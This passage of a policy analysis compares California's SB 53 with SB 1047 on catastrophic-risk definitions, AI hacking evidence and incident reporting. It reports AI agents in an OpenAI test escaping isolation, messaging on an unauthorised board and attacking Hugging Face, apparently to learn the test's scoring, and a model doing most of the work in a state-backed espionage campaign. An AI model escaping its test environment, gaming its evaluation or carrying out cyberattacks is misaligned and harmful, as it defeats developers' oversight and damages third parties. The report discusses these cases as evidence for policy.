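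| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Same, but a fall in share values does not count |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Same | A single incident |
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Same | Same |
| Hacking | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | Same | A cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
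| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Adds murder and assault by name | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | Same | Same |
| Public information | No exclusion | No exclusion | Excluded if available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model |

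Staff did not explain why they halved the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. No test in the debate could have helped them choose between the two numbers, because none measured how many people an attack would hurt.

The change to a single incident matters more for the evidence. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to carry out 60 ransomware attacks that cost $20 million each. The $1.2 billion total could have met the July definition as one scheme, but under the signed law the attacks would probably count as 60 separate incidents, each far too small to qualify. The low cost per attack that Fang and colleagues had estimated for GPT-4 mainly suggests a risk of many small attacks, so it was more relevant to the July wording.

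In other respects, SB 53 covers more than SB 1047 did. Its cyber clause is not limited to attacks on critical infrastructure, so an attack on a bank's customers or a retail chain could qualify if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

The Legislature also weakened its statement about the evidence. The July bill declared that "there is growing evidence" that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks unless developers took care, and the Legislature changed this to "there is concern" in the final law. Nobody had withdrawn the companies' test results, and the bill author's statement in the Senate's floor analysis of 12 September still referred to growing evidence. The weaker finding is easier to defend and is enough to justify a disclosure law, but it gives less support to anyone who later wants to restrict a model's release.

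### Which test results fit which wording

If human hackers in an experiment broke into twice as many systems with a model's help, the result would have been direct evidence of a dangerous capability under the July clause, because the model assisted in an attack. The signed law does not count such a result, however much damage the attacks might do, because a person directed them.

Google's warning has the same problem, because its critical level concerned the help a model gives to attackers. The law requires developers to describe thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and after September those capabilities no longer included helping a human hacker. Google would still have to cover autonomous hacking, and a model that is good at assisting attackers will often be good at attacking alone. But the warning helped to justify the disclosure duty, and that duty no longer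 clearly applies to the ability the warning described.

| Result | July clause | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Human hackers do better with a model | Direct evidence | Does not fit the clause |
| GPT-4 exploits published weaknesses as an agent (2024) | Direct evidence | Relevant, but covers one step against a target that people chose |
| o3 breaks into a simulated shop when given part of the attack code (2025) | Evidence of assistance | Weak, because it needed human help |
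| Mythos Preview completes a 32-step simulated attack (2026) | Direct evidence | Strong evidence of autonomy, but none about damage |

The clause's scope depends heavily on the word "meaningful", which the law does not define. In every hacking test, a person gives the model an instruction at the start. If choosing the target counts as meaningful supervision, the clause covers little except models that attack on their own initiative. Otherwise, it also covers attacks in which a criminal types one sentence and leaves the model to work. Solve rates don't show how often a person intervened or whether each intervention changed the outcome, so developers could make their results more useful by recording both.

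In their September analysis, committee staff still justified the narrower clause partly by observing that a frontier model could write the code for a virus, even though the clause no longer covered writing malware for a human attacker.

The clause on weapons kept its wording, and two kinds of study are relevant to it. A developer can show that a model's help is "expert-level" by comparing the model with experts, as the Virology Capabilities Test did. Showing that the help would "materially contribute" to mass casualties requires an estimate of how much difference it makes, which is what uplift trials are for. Both kinds of study are needed, because expert advice may be useless to a person who cannot carry it out.

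The new exclusion for public information also affects which biology results count. SB 1047 left unclear whether a model that combined scattered public facts was providing new information. In SB 53, the phrase "in a substantially similar form" suggests that such a combination is new information unless someone has already published a similar one. The MIT exercise would still be weak evidence, because its protocols were already in print. Tests of troubleshooting are more relevant, because a public source rarely explains why a particular experiment failed.

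SB 53 also uses a more practical baseline than SB 1047, which counted smaller AI models as public sources. SB 53 excludes only information available from a source other than a foundation model, which in practice means websites, books and papers. Trials like RAND's and OpenAI's, in which the control group had only the internet, come close to using this baseline.

### What opponents still disputed

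The Chamber of Progress continued to dispute the evidence. In a letter that committee staff printed in July, it objected that the definition of catastrophic risk covered "hypothetical scenarios that may not reflect real-world AI capabilities or threats", and it called the evasion of human control a highly abstract risk. It argued that companies might face investigation over assumptions about "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done".

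In its letter, the group criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that was not in the July text of the bill, and attributed the phrase "materially likely" to a definition that did not contain it. The group's proposed alternative also undermines its main complaint, because it wanted the law to select models partly by their capabilities, which a state can do only by relying on tests of what models might enable.

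The California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade associations, which had earlier argued that the danger was imaginary, now accepted that there were "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". They opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, arguing that it should select models by risk instead of by the size of their developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer could build a powerful model.

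They also cited the governor's experts against the bill. They wrote that the July definition ignored marginal risk because it included abilities that ordinary software already had, such as assisting in a cyberattack. This was a fair criticism of the wording, since even a program that checks an attacker's spelling arguably assists in the attack. The letter asked for a narrower definition that left out cyber threats, publicly available data and contributions that made no material difference, among other things.

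The Legislature accepted much of this, but it changed the cyber clause more than the argument justified. A marginal-risk standard would have excluded a model that repeats a hacking textbook but still covered one that makes a major attack ten times cheaper. The signed law excludes both whenever a person remains meaningfully in charge.

By September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations no longer contested the definition of catastrophic risk. In the letter the committee printed that month, they still objected to selecting developers by revenue, and complained about trade secrets, whistleblower rules, penalties and responsibility for models that other companies had modified. The Chamber of Progress was still listed as an opponent, although staff noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

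### Support from Anthropic and criticism of a law without mitigation

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's September list of supporters, and none appeared under its own name on the list of opponents. Anthropic's letter praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the bill's duties would formalise what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did.

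The letter contained no test results and, unlike Anthropic's August 2024 letter on SB 1047, no forecast of misuse. Anthropic argued that competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes unless a law required them, an argument that does not depend on how close any model is to enabling mass harm. Anthropic overstated the effect when it wrote that the law would hold all covered models to "this standard", because each company writes the framework it must follow.

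Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, centred its criticism on this in a late 2025 paper, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI called the law a good first step but pointed out that a developer could publish a framework promising to do essentially nothing. Even a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no statutory duty to reduce it. ARI also objected that nobody would routinely check whether companies kept their promises. It quoted Newsom, who had signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

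ARI was right about the minimum the law requires, but most large developers have promised more than that. A company that publishes a framework must comply with it, so the Attorney General can sue if the company promised to add safeguards at a certain threshold and didn't. But the company can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also may not deter a large company from breaking a promise, since the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the committee's version. If delaying a product for a month would cost a developer $100 million, a $1 million fine would be a minor expense even if it were certain.

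As an alternative, ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators there had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Enforcing that ban would have required stronger evidence, because a state would have to show how likely a disaster was. ARI cited the sentence in the governor's expert report about growing evidence of weapons risks "for novices", but the tests behind that sentence had not included any novices.

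### Two real attacks

In November 2025, six weeks after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

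The law had not yet taken effect, but the case is a useful test of its wording. The July clause plainly covered the attack, because the model had conducted or assisted in it. Coverage under the final clause depends on whether the hackers' few decisions amounted to meaningful human supervision. They probably did, because the hackers picked the targets and approved the main steps, so a model can do nearly all the work of an attack that the final clause does not cover.

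The campaign would have been too small to qualify in any case, since Anthropic reported no deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in losses. The law counts intangible property, so the theft of valuable secrets might one day reach that figure, although a court would have to decide whether an owner who still has the original has lost anything. The campaign showed that capable attackers were willing to hand most of an operation to a model, which laboratory tests could not show.

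The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, fits the final clause much better. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

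OpenAI did not know about the attack, so nobody there could have supervised it, and on almost any reading it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The agents had arguably also evaded their developer's control, the risk that the Chamber of Progress had called abstract a year earlier. But neither OpenAI nor METR reported mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The intrusion is strong evidence that models can behave as the clause describes, but much weaker evidence that such behaviour would cause a disaster.

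It also exposed a gap in the duty to report incidents. The July text required a report when a developer's loss of control of a model caused injury or any amount of property damage. The signed law requires one only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's clearest remaining obligation would have come from another category, which covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test is not necessarily deception, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. If the category did apply, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August.

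### What the public can learn from the law

An outsider might not know whether OpenAI or anyone else had filed a report. The law exempts incident reports, employees' disclosures and companies' assessments of internal use from California's public records rules. Officials may share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they don't have to publish them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. An enforcement case would be easier to see, because the Attorney General has to go to court to collect a penalty.

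The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review recent evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and advise the Legislature on whether to change which models and developers the law covers. This is the closest the law comes to the continuing study of AI capabilities that Newsom demanded in his veto. But the department has no duty to advise on the definition of catastrophic risk. Even if it found that hackers with AI assistants had become a greater danger than autonomous models, it would have no mandate to propose a change to the cyber clause.
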